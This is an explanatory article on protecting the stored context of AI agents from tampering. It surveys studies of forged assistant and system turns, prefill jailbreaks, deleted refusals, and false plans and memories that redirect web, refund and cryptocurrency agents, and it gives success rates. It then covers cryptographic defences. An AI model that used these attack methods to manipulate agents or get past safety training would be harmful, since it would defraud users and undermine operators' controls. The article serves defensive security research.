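# Protecting the Integrity of Agent Context Stored Outside the Model

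## What context is stored outside the model, and who can edit it?

A large language model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing of the exchange afterwards. When a chatbot seems to remember what a customer wrote ten minutes ago, other software has saved the conversation and sent it to the model again with the newest message. The same is true of an agent, which is a model that can use outside programs, such as an order database or a payment system, over many steps. The software that runs the agent, usually called the harness, stores the conversation, calls the model and carries out the actions the model requests. The agent's stored context is everything the harness keeps outside the model and sends back to it.

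Protecting the integrity of stored context means making sure that nobody has changed it between calls. The model has no other copy of its past to compare with the one it receives, so anyone who can edit the store can change what the model treats as its own earlier words or as a database's response.

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the API for Claude models is stateless by default, so developers send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". Google's *Manage application history* likewise advises developers to store the sequence of messages, each with its text and role.

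A transcript is the ordered list of messages in one conversation, and each message has a label called its role. A system message contains the developer's instructions, a user message contains what the person typed, and an assistant turn contains the model's earlier output. Agents add tool calls, which are requests for the harness to run a program, and tool results, which contain what the program returned.

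A role label does not prove who wrote the message. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude, and its sample code includes one that a person wrote by hand. Its models after the 4.5 generation reject a prefill, which is text that a developer places in a final assistant turn for the model to continue, but developers can still write any earlier assistant turn. A system message partway through a conversation also has the same authority as the instructions at the top, so a single stored line with that label can strongly affect the model's behavior.

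Besides the transcript, context stored outside the model includes summaries and memory files. When a conversation grows longer than the model can read at once, the harness drops old messages or replaces them with a summary, which the model reads instead. Memory files carry facts and rules from one conversation to the next. Microsoft's *AI recommendation poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a standing rule to respond formally. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose memory file records which outside service may review confidential code.

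### Who can write to the store

Some applications store the transcript in the customer's browser, which returns it with every new message. The customer, and any program that runs with the customer's permissions, can edit it. *Context manipulation attacks*, a study of agents that operate web browsers, contrasts context on a secure central server with agent memory, which client devices or third-party applications often manage. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites a survey in which eight of seventeen website chatbot plugins sent conversation histories without any integrity check.

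When the transcript is stored on the application's own server, the customer can no longer edit it directly. It can still be edited by the company's developers, its database administrators, every other program with a password to the database, and any outsider who finds a flaw in one of those programs. Snyk's *How chat memory manipulation can ruin your AI system* reports a demonstration against a car rental chatbot. The bot first refused, correctly, to cancel a booking. The tester then used a flaw in an unrelated search function to add six false messages to the chat database, making it appear that the bot had granted the customer an exception. At the next request, the bot cancelled the booking against company policy. This was one simplified demonstration by a firm that sells code-scanning tools, and the report gives no success rate, but it shows that an attacker can change a bot's behavior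 through a flaw in a separate part of the application.

If a third-party service stores the memory, its staff can also edit it, as can anyone who obtains the application's access key. Jin and colleagues identify both exposed external storage and poorly protected storage on the user's device as ways an attacker can get in. Giovanny and colleagues point out that when several agents share one memory, each agent can write what the others will read.

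The model provider can also store the conversation. OpenAI's Conversations API stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs. OpenAI saves ordinary responses for 30 days by default, but that limit does not apply to conversations. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but its threads expire five minutes after the last request. Even when the provider stores the conversation, the model still has to read all of it again, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as new input.

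A conversation stored by the provider can contain text the model didn't write. According to OpenAI's *Create a conversation*, a developer can supply the opening items of a stored conversation, up to 20 at a time. The provider can also edit stored conversations, which matters when a chat becomes evidence in court. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *VCT* that providers alone control how they store and present these histories, so the other side in a dispute cannot tell whether a record is genuine or complete. Kupchik (2025) showed in *AIKatz* that a person holding a user's login token could also read, delete or add to the user's chats. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all filed this finding as informational.

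That work fed into ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. Entry AML.T0092, *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, covers an adversary who deletes or edits messages, or creates new threads, to hide earlier tampering or attempts to extract private information. The adversary needs the victim's authentication tokens or direct access to the chat interface. Many desktop applications load a conversation only once, when it opens, so the victim may see no sign of the change. MITRE created the entry in October 2025 and grades it "Demonstrated", a step below "Realized", the grade for techniques attackers have used in real incidents. The entry is about deceiving the person who rereads the chat, but the same access also lets the adversary change what the model reads next, which is the larger worry for an agent that can spend money.

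### Five edits to one conversation

For example, a shop might use an agent to handle refunds. In message 1, a customer asks for a refund. Message 2 is the agent's tool call to look up the order, and message 3 is the tool result, which shows that the refund period has passed. The agent refuses in message 4, and the customer asks again in message 5. The harness now sends all five messages to the model, which produces the sixth.

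Someone with write access to the store has five basic moves.

| Edit | Change to the store | What the model then reads |
|---|---|---|
| Alter | Message 3 now reports that the refund period is still open | A refusal that contradicts the shop's own order system |
| Insert | A new assistant turn after message 4 grants an exception | A promise that the agent never made |
| Delete | Message 4 disappears | A customer who is still waiting for an answer |
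| Reorder | Message 4 moves ahead of message 2 | A refusal that came before any check of the order |
| Roll back | The store returns to its state after message 1 | A first request, with nothing looked up or refused |

Some of these edits help a dishonest customer more than others. Altering message 3 or inserting a promise gives the model a reason to pay. Deleting the refusal mostly gives the customer another chance to ask, since the tool result is still there. Deleting a message that records a payment can cost money, because an agent with no record of the first refund may issue a second.

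A rolled-back transcript looks much like one that is missing its end, but the old copy was once the full and correct record, so any seal that the harness saved with it is still valid. Memory files can be rolled back in the same way. If the shop shortened its refund period last month and someone restores the older file, the agent will apply the old, longer period, which the shop wrote but has since withdrawn.

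Some changes to stored context are legitimate. Xing and colleagues note that chat products let users edit an earlier question, regenerate a reply or delete a conversation, so a single "true" history may not exist. A protective scheme has to allow these changes and still detect any others.

### Tampering and persuasion

All five edits are out-of-band, meaning someone changes the store directly without going through the agent's normal inputs. In-band attacks arrive through those inputs. Jin and colleagues base their threat model on this distinction, and which defences can help depends largely on it.

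The best-known in-band attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Suppose the refund customer had put such an instruction in the order's delivery note. The order system returns the note as part of message 3, and the harness records it exactly, so the transcript is accurate but contains the attacker's instruction. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tests a back-office assistant under these conditions. The attacker controls some of the documents the assistant reads but cannot edit the memory store or the user's own messages, and tries to make a payment or data transfer go wrong in a later session.

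Attackers can also plant memories through ordinary use. MITRE ATLAS has a separate entry for this, *Memory*, because assistants save memories during normal conversation and an injected instruction can trigger the same feature. Microsoft warns that the assistant then treats the planted "fact" as a legitimate user preference. Background summarisation is another route, and *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) describes how it can turn an unverified remark into a permanent entry in a user's profile. The harness's own summariser writes that entry and has full permission to do so.

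A check that the store is unchanged will detect an out-of-band edit but none of these in-band cases. Giovanny and colleagues make the more general point that whether a defence can detect a false statement depends on where the statement enters the system, not on its content. The check detects a false sentence that an intruder writes into the stored history, but not the same sentence when it arrives in a document from an approved source. The boundary between in-band and out-of-band is sometimes unclear. Jin and colleagues count it as out-of-band when the operator of an outside tool rewrites the tool's description after the user has approved it, although the new text reaches the agent over the usual connection.

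### What "unchanged" can mean

Security engineers distinguish four properties of a stored record. Integrity means that nobody has changed the record since its author wrote it. Authenticity means that the party named as its author did write it. Freshness means that the record is the latest version, not an older genuine one. Completeness means that nothing that happened is missing from it. Any one of these can fail in the refund conversation while the other three hold.

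If the shop's order system overwrites its own message 3 with a different date, only integrity fails. The message still has the right author, the version is the latest and all five messages are present, but the text is no longer what the agent received when it refused. Authenticity can fail without an attacker. For example, a shop employee might briefly take over the chat and type message 4, which the harness records as an assistant turn. Even if nobody changes the message afterwards, the model will treat it as its own decision.

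The memory file gives a clearer example of a freshness failure. The transcript is intact and the shop did write the file with the refund rule, but the file is last month's version. Completeness fails alone if the agent also consulted a manager before refusing the refund, the manager approved an exception, and the harness crashed before saving the reply. Every message in the store is then genuine and current, but the manager's approval is missing.

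Message 3 could satisfy all four and still be false if the order system had the wrong purchase date all along. Giovanny and colleagues state this as a formal limit of their method, which verifies that the history is the one the system stored, but not that the stored history is true.

### Hashes, MACs and signatures

Three cryptographic tools do most of the work in the defences that researchers have proposed. The simplest is a hash, a function H that turns a text m of any length into a short fingerprint H(m) of fixed length. A good hash function is collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same fingerprint. The harness computes H over the five messages, saves the result, and computes it again before the next call. If one byte has changed, the fingerprints differ. In tests by Giovanny and colleagues, this comparison caught all 126 edits to stored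 history for each model and raised no false alarms, as the mathematics predicts. But a hash involves no secret. An intruder who can write to both the transcript and the saved fingerprint simply computes a new one, so the fingerprint has to live somewhere the intruder cannot reach. (Linking each message's fingerprint to the one before it yields a hash chain.)

A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key k. The harness computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) for the text m and stores it beside the text. Someone who edits message 3 without knowing k cannot produce the matching tag, even with full control of the database. If the harness tags each message separately, an intruder can still delete message 4 together with its tag, or swap two messages along with their tags, and every remaining tag will be valid. A single tag over the whole transcript reveals these changes, but an intruder can still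 restore an earlier version, such as the transcript after message 1, with the valid tag it had then. Everyone who can check a MAC holds the key and could have made the tag, so the shop can use a MAC to protect itself against intruders but not to prove to a suspicious customer that the shop itself left the transcript unaltered.

A digital signature uses separate keys for signing and verifying. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature s = Sign(sk, m), and anyone with the matching public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, s). The public key can't be used to forge a signature, so a customer, an auditor or a court can verify the record independently. Xing and colleagues have both the user and the server sign a fingerprint of the account's whole state, so that neither can later disown it. Signatures don't solve the freshness problem because, as Jin and colleagues explain, rolling back the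 stored state also rolls back any reference stored beside it.

Signatures also become unreliable if someone breaks the mathematics behind them. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithms, but they said that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and that they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. This is a good reason to use a post-quantum scheme from the start when signing transcripts that someone may need to verify years from now.

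## What happens when a chatbot's past replies are forged or deleted?

A visitor who can edit a website chatbot's transcript can make the chatbot appear to have said anything. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (*When AI Meets the Web*, 2025) measured how many real websites allow this and how much it helps an attacker. Their survey of 17 chatbot plugins is the one Giovanny and colleagues cite. A plugin is a ready-made component that connects a website to a commercial language model, so a small business can offer a chatbot without building one.

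The researchers searched an August 2024 snapshot of the public web for traces of the 17 plugins and found them on 10,417 sites. They visited 200 of these sites, and 125 had a chatbot that answered. They also installed each plugin on a test site of their own and read the traffic between the browser and the server.

Eight of the plugins took the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking whether it had been altered, and about 8,000 of the sites used them. All eight accepted forged assistant turns, and seven also accepted forged system messages. The other nine plugins kept the history on a server, with the model provider, or in a continuous connection to the browser.

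### How much a forged message adds

Kaya and colleagues first tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen live sites, all running the most popular plugin, by trying to make each chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. When simply asked, 1% of the chatbots did so, compared with 56% when sent a forged system message and 55% when sent a forged assistant turn. However, the forged messages, unlike the simple question, also contained an instruction to reveal the text, so the comparison mixes the effects of that instruction and the role label.

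A laboratory test separates the two better. The researchers built a copy of a typical shop chatbot and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They put the attacker's instructions either in an ordinary user message, which is all a secure plugin allows, or in a forged assistant turn. They ran each combination ten times per model. The table gives the average success rates across the 11 models.

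| Attacker's aim | Developer's instructions | User message | Forged assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the hidden instructions | Basic | 28% | 41% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| | Strict, with a ban on coding | 1% | 42% |
| Write computer code for the attacker | Basic | 10% | 59% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% |
| | Strict, with a ban on coding | 0% | 15% |
| Send staff a malicious link through a notification tool | Basic | 37% | 48% |
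| | Strict | 38% | 67% |
| | Strict, with a ban on coding | 37% | 71% |

Forged system messages often had an even stronger effect than forged assistant turns. At the time, only OpenAI's models accepted system messages in the middle of a conversation. Under strict instructions, those five models wrote code in 62% of runs with a forged system message and 22% with a forged assistant turn.

Kaya and colleagues estimate that forging the conversation history makes unintended behavior three to eight times more likely. For unauthorized tasks such as coding, they give success rates of 25% to 100% when a plugin lets visitors write in other roles, and 0% to 25% when it does not. As the table shows, the average for forged assistant turns alone can fall below 25% if the developer has explicitly banned the task.

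The notification tool is the most relevant case for agents, and strict instructions did not protect it. Google's three models sent the malicious link in every run even when the attacker wrote as an ordinary user, so forgery could not raise the rate. On Anthropic's three models, under the strictest instructions, forgery raised the rate of sending the link from 33% to 100%. By April 2025, 144 chatbots on the most popular plugin had tools enabled, and 42 of them used tools that the site's developers had defined, for purposes such as order tracking.

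All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. The weakness in the plugins does not depend on the model, though. Site owners had almost no way to notice a forgery, because none of the eight plugins' dashboards showed any sign of one. The dashboards listed the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had overwritten it, and they left out system messages. An owner looking into a strange answer would therefore have seen a different conversation from the one the model received. With three of the plugins, however, the owner could have found the forged messages in the model provider's logs.

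Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight developers in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The developer of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved the history to its own servers by December. The second most popular plugin's developer acknowledged the problem but said some customers' workflows depend on editing messages. Its plugin still accepts forged histories but now logs a warning when it detects one. The other six developers had either not replied or not acted when the researchers published.

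### False facts in the model's own words

The forged assistant turns in these tests contained instructions. An intruder might instead forge an ordinary reply that states something false, hoping that the model builds on it. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, tested this on three smaller commercial models in 15-turn sessions. The model first answered questions about a well-established fact. At the fifth turn, the researchers introduced a false version of that fact, and they counted how often the model affirmed it from then on.

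They introduced the same falsehood in five ways. For each combination, the table gives the share of 1,100 later replies that affirmed the falsehood.

| How the falsehood reached the model | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a forged version of the model's own last reply | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| In a plausible but unsound argument | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| In a paper that the user cited | 0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
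| In a block styled as a verified system lookup | 0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| In an order to treat the falsehood as true | 0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

Only the first row involves a forged past reply, for which the highest rate was 2.5%. In the other four, the true fact remained in the history and the attack came in the current message. The 94% therefore measures how readily a model obeys an order, and Giovanny and colleagues note that obeying is not the same as believing.

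That result is reassuring, but it covers an unusually easy case. The falsehoods contradicted facts such as one plus one equals two, which every model has learned in training and can use to reject a forged claim. The study doesn't test claims like the forged promise in the refund example, which a model can't check against its training because the training data doesn't include the shop chatbot's recent conversations.

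Forged replies can sometimes make a model get even a known fact wrong. The researchers ran a much shorter test on the full-size GPT-5.4, using a two-turn history and asking for a one-word answer. After a forged history about one plus one, the probability of the correct answer fell from almost 100% to about 44%, and the model answered incorrectly. For the four other facts they tried, the correct answer remained the most likely.

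### Forged agreements and refusals

A forged reply can also show the model agreeing or refusing to help. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such replies on eight more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They collected real computer security questions from a public forum and chose 50 ambiguous ones, which either an honest professional or a criminal might plausibly ask. Each model received each question in three ways: alone, after two forged replies agreeing to help with an earlier copy of the question, and after two forged replies refusing.

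With no history, the models complied fully in 75.3% of cases, compared with 81.0% after forged agreement and 57.8% after forged refusal. Forged refusals therefore lowered compliance, which an attacker would not want, by about three times as much as forged agreements raised it. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment, the gap between agreement and refusal remained, but the small gain from agreement over no history varied.

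A follow-up used 20 questions and histories of equal length. The models complied in 67 of 160 cases after a forged refusal, 108 after a forged agreement to an unrelated task, and 123 after a forged agreement to the same task. Most of the difference therefore appeared even when the forged agreement was to an unrelated task.

Invented histories can also make models less likely to comply. In another part of the study, Yang and colleagues preceded a request with a scripted dialogue that broke the task into stages. Full compliance unexpectedly fell from 74.2% to 57.2%. Among the replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 5% of those that continued to comply. It seems that a history can make a model more cautious by showing where the conversation is heading.

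### Forged openings

A prefill forges the start of the model's next reply, unlike the forgeries described so far, which are complete messages from earlier in the conversation. Two studies measured how often prefills lead models to produce harmful material, and their results look very different.

*Sockpuppeting* (Do, 2026) reports a test of 11 models by the security company Trend Micro, though the published results list only ten. Three of the ten were behind services that rejected the prefill, so the attack never reached the model. The other seven accepted it, and each received 420 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 8.3%.

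These rates don't isolate the effect of the prefill, because Do reports no test without one for comparison, and the most successful attempts combined it with an invented persona and a forged agreement earlier in the conversation. Trend Micro also sells the scanner that ran the tests. Still, the results show that some forged openings succeed even against models that resist most of them.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, ran a larger and better controlled study at the research nonprofit FAR.AI. They tested 50 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their main test, they tried 23 styles of forged opening, with five versions of each, on each of 179 clearly harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges both rated the reply as strong help with the request.

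For nearly all of the large recent models, at least one of the 115 prefill attempts succeeded on almost every request. For the most resistant model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, at least one succeeded on 75% of requests. The researchers also sent each request 115 times with no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still produced harmful replies to 83% of the requests, so prefilling had little room to raise the rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused much more reliably without a prefill, but even a single style of prefill, tried five times, succeeded on more than 90% of requests.

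Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how they count successful attacks. Do's percentages are the share of all attempts that succeeded, whereas Struppek and colleagues count an attack on a request as successful if any attempt works. Do's measure is closer to the risk from an intruder who makes one edit and leaves, while the other fits an attacker who can keep trying, as anyone can with a model on their own computer.

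Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Results were more mixed for models that reason before answering, several of which wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a success for the attacker, which makes sense if the attacker runs the model at home but overstates the danger in a product that hides the reasoning. Against GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests when the forged text opened the reasoning, but on at least 99% when it opened the final answer.

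### Why forged replies work

One common explanation is that models stay consistent with what they appear to have said already. For prefill, the mathematics makes this plausible. A model writes its reply one token, or word fragment, at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is everything before the reply and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens of the reply so far. Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote those earlier tokens. If an attacker fixes the first k of them, the model makes its first choice at token k + 1, after an opening that it would probably never have written.

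Safety training makes this worse, according to both Do and Struppek and colleagues. It teaches models to give refusal words a high probability at the start of a reply to a harmful request, and a forged opening takes the model past that point. But skipping that point cannot fully explain why forged openings work, because a generic phrase of agreement would then work about as well as one that names the topic. Across six large models, generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%.

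The evidence for consistency across separate messages is weaker. Giovanny and colleagues found that, on both models that could be fooled at all, a falsehood was less persuasive in the model's own words than when it came from a user. If models simply stood by their past replies, the reverse should have been true. The follow-up by Yang and colleagues is a little more favorable, since agreement to the same task helped more than agreement to an unrelated one, but most of the effect looks like a general tendency to continue in the same manner.

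The other explanation is that models treat some roles as more trustworthy than others. Providers train them to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system messages outrank user messages and tool outputs. Kaya and colleagues argue that this training leaves a gap because its examples teach models to refuse attacks written in the user role. If someone changes only the role label, the same words get a higher rank, which is a case the training didn't cover.

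Their laboratory test is the best evidence for this, because the attacker's instructions stayed nearly the same while the role changed. The results include some odd exceptions, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which under basic instructions revealed its hidden instructions in nine of ten runs when a user asked, but in only one of ten when the request came in a forged assistant turn. The researchers also did not train a model on examples with forged roles to see whether the weakness went away, so their explanation of the cause is still a hypothesis.

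The two explanations are also hard to tell apart because an assistant turn is both the model's own past text and a message with a particular label. One could compare a forged assistant turn with a user message that quotes the same words, but none of these experiments did so.

### Deleted refusals

An intruder may prefer to delete a reply, such as the agent's refusal in message 4 of the refund example. None of the experiments described here removed only a genuine refusal from a conversation and compared what the model did next. The effect has to be inferred from studies that compare requests with and without an earlier refusal visible to the model.

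The results from Yang and colleagues come closest to testing the deletion of refusals. Models complied with ambiguous requests 17.5 percentage points less often after forged refusals than with no history, which suggests that removing refusals could raise compliance by the same amount. However, the history contained two refusals, both forged, and the version without history also lacked the earlier requests. For clearly harmless questions, compliance could hardly rise, because the models complied in 397 of 400 cases even after forged refusals.

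Genuine refusals produce less uniform results. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) studied a sales technique in which someone asks for too much, gets turned down, and then asks for less. Jordan gave nine models a request designed to be refused, then a milder version that asked for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Jordan compared the answers with those to the milder request on its own.

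| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

An intruder who erased the refused exchange would therefore make Gemini 3.1 Pro more likely to grant the customer's request and Claude Opus 5 less likely. Jordan attributes the pattern to models staying consistent with their own previous turn, so the outcome depends on how much the refusal ruled out. A model that objected only to the excessive part of a request can grant the rest without contradicting itself. This is an interpretation of the results, and it does not predict how a given model will react.

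The type of request also matters. Jordan repeated the experiment with requests that models had refused in public safety tests. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. No model became significantly more willing to comply after its own refusal, and Claude Opus 5 became 13.3 points less willing. In the main experiment, even a harmless question and answer before the request lowered compliance on all nine models. Deleting only the refusal from a chat would therefore not make the model respond as it would in a fresh conversation.

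Records of ordinary use offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion as Yang and colleagues'. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) analyzes how people write stories with chatbots. After a refusal, users sometimes sent the same request again word for word, either in the same conversation or in a new one. Among those who tried both, the repeated request got past the refusal 7% of the time in the same conversation and 28% of the time in a new one. The difference may have other causes, though, because a new conversation removes everything else along with the refusal, and users choose when to start one.

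Deletion is standard practice for one kind of refusal. Anthropic's API can stop a reply and signal that the request was declined. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole history. Otherwise, the refusals will continue. A gap where a refused exchange used to be is therefore not by itself a sign of tampering, so a protective scheme has to record that the harness made the deletion, and when. Anthropic's guidance doesn't measure how a model reacts to a missing refusal.

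### Why some providers reject prefill

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended that developers use prefill to skip introductions, get output in a fixed format, and keep the model in character during role-play. Prefill works well for these purposes, and also works for attackers, because the model continues from whatever text it is given.

OpenAI decided against offering prefill. One of its engineers, quoted by Do, wrote on the company's forum that it was useful for developers but "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Anthropic dropped prefill with the Claude 4.6 models, and its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* advises developers to put instructions in the system message instead. In Trend Micro's tests, Amazon's Bedrock service also rejected prefills for the DeepSeek and Meta models it hosts.

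The check is simple and reliable, since the service only has to look at the role of the last message. Where a service applied it, none of Trend Micro's 420 attempts per model succeeded. However, the same model may be available through another service that doesn't apply the check. OpenAI's API blocks prefills for GPT-4o, but Microsoft's Azure accepted them. Popular programs for running open-weight models accept prefills by default, and people who run such a model themselves can remove any check.

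The rule also doesn't protect earlier messages. Yang and colleagues could still insert forged agreements and refusals earlier in conversations with the Claude 4.6 models. Kaya and colleagues placed a genuine user message after each forged turn, so a rule about the last message would have stopped none of their attacks. Some providers now check certain other parts of the history, and some newer models can detect forged text. But developers have legitimate reasons to write earlier assistant turns, and most services let them. If someone inserts a false promise into the refund conversation, the customer's latest message still comes last, so the request satisfies the rule.

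## What happens when an agent's tool results, plans or memories are edited?

A chatbot that trusts a forged message usually gives a bad answer, but an agent can also act on the message. If its record is edited to show that a manager approved a refund, it may send the money before anyone reads the transcript. If its plan is edited to include entering the user's address on a website, it may disclose the address without telling the user.

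Keeping passwords away from the model does not remove this danger. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency, keeps wallet keys in separate plugins that the model cannot read. But Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* that the model still decides when to call those plugins. An attacker who misleads the model can therefore spend the money without learning the key, and nobody can reverse a blockchain payment.

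### False steps in a web agent's plan

A web agent operates a browser for its user, for example to find a recipe or compare products. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) tested two open-source web agents, both of which used GPT-4o to make decisions. Browser-use has a single controller, which chooses each step from the user's goal and a stored record of the steps so far. Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of steps and a second component that carries them out in the browser. After each step, the planner compares progress with the plan and revises the plan if necessary.

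The attacker in this study could add text to the agent's stored context but could not change the user's request, the web pages, the developer's instructions or the code. The researchers added false steps to Agent-E's plan, an attack they call plan injection. Browser-use has no separate plan, so they added false entries to its stored history.

On Agent-E, the attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's aim. False steps that dictated an opinion succeeded in 70.7% of runs when the researchers inserted them bluntly, and in 94.7% when the steps fitted the topic of the request. False steps that dictated a wrong fact succeeded in 0% and 18.7% of runs, respectively. This fits what Giovanny and colleagues found for forged replies, since a model can't check an opinion against its training.

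When the attack aimed to leak personal data, the false plan's connection to the user's goal mattered most. Unrelated steps never worked, while steps on the same topic worked in 35.6% of runs. The rate rose to 53.3% when the plan led from the user's goal to the attacker's through plausible steps. For example, one plan went from a recipe search to nearby restaurants, which gave the agent a reason to use the user's address, and then to the attacker's website. The increase is 17.7 percentage points, or about 50% more leaks, though the paper's abstract reports it as 17.7%.

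The researchers then compared false plans with prompt injection through web pages, using both to try to obtain the user's name, address and date of birth in 45 browsing tasks. Without defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Prompt injection succeeded far less often when the developer's instructions included safety guidelines and when markers around web content told the model to treat it as data. These defences worked even when the attacker's text appeared every time the agent retrieved something. But a false plan added only once still succeeded in 46% of cases on Agent-E and 63% on Browser-use, probably because an agent is supposed to follow its own plan, so nothing marks the plan as untrusted.

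Patlan and colleagues say the gap between the two attacks is up to threefold, but their introduction uses the same figure to compare false steps that lead plausibly from the user's goal with unrelated ones. The exact rates in the text support the second comparison, at 63% for plausible steps and 19% for unrelated ones on Browser-use. Either way, Agent-E's planner gave some protection because it rejected steps that did not fit the user's request, though it could not tell who had written a step that did fit.

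### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

ElizaOS agents keep a single history for all their users and platforms in an external database, and reload the recent part with each request. Online communities value this shared history because the agent can remind members of earlier decisions. Because the history is shared, one false entry can also affect every user, and neither ElizaOS nor the model checks who wrote an entry.

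Patlan and colleagues demonstrated an out-of-band edit on an agent that makes transfers on the Cosmos blockchain network. They inserted one false user message into the agent's database to redirect future transfers to another address. When a user then asked for an ordinary transfer, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker. The researchers ran the attack on a test network and report no success rate.

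They also added a false history to the store without database access. On Discord, they sent an ElizaOS agent a message that imitated several entries in its log and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When a user on X later requested a transfer, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address.

To measure the effect, the researchers built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 166 tasks and 685 attacks. The tasks cover basic blockchain operations, trading, and voting in online organizations. In the Financial Cryptography 2026 version of the study, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues give full results for four models on the multi-step tasks. They placed the same false text either among the agent's retrieved memories or in data returned by a tool. The tool attack also included a persuasive introduction that named the user and the model, which gave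 it an advantage over the memory attack.

The table shows the results for two of the models on trading tasks.

| Model | Developer's instructions | Attack success, tool data | Attack success, memory | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 75% | 96% | 87% |
| | Security warnings | 22% | 74% | 91% |
| | Ask the user to confirm | 4% | 44% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Basic | under 1% | 74% | 95% |
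| | Security warnings | under 1% | 57% | 94% |
| | Ask the user to confirm | under 1% | 36% | 78% |

Attacks succeeded more often through false memories than through false tool data in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, task type and instructions. The difference was most striking for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which almost always ignored the attacker's text in tool data but followed it 55.1% of the time, on average, when the text appeared as a memory.

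Asking for confirmation helped most, but GPT-4o completed only 14% of ordinary trading tasks under that rule, probably because it kept stopping to wait for an answer. Three programs that detect prompt injection did not help much, and the best one missed about half of the false memories. Patlan and colleagues suspect that these programs look for commands, whereas a false memory reads like something the agent has already accepted.

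Fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples, worked much better. The researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. The attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, compared with 55.4% when using security warnings alone, and the model became slightly better at ordinary tasks. However, the test used only single-step tasks in the same field as the training examples. The researchers do not report how the trained model performs against an attacker who adapts to the training.

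CrAIBench adds the false memory to the model's input instead of breaking into a live database. The conference paper doesn't test direct edits because they require a more powerful attacker. The model receives the same text either way, so the difference matters little to how it responds. The results therefore show a good deal about what a false memory can do, but they don't measure how often an intruder could plant one.

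### Memory files in newer agents

More recent models have also trusted false memories. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and keeps its memories and rules in ordinary text files. They connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and the computer's files. They then tried to provoke 12 harmful actions, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger or cancelling every customer's subscription.

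In one part of the study, the researchers put false entries in the files before the session began, as an intruder with access to the computer could. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| Model | No false entry | False entry in the memory file | False entry in the profile or rules files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 98.3% | 93.1% |
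| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 100% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 80.0% | 60.8% |

In one case, which closely resembles the refund example, a false memory recorded that the owner regularly issued refunds in batches. When a later message requested the usual refunds, the agent paid them without asking for confirmation. Without the false memory, it treated a batch of refunds as a serious financial step and asked first.

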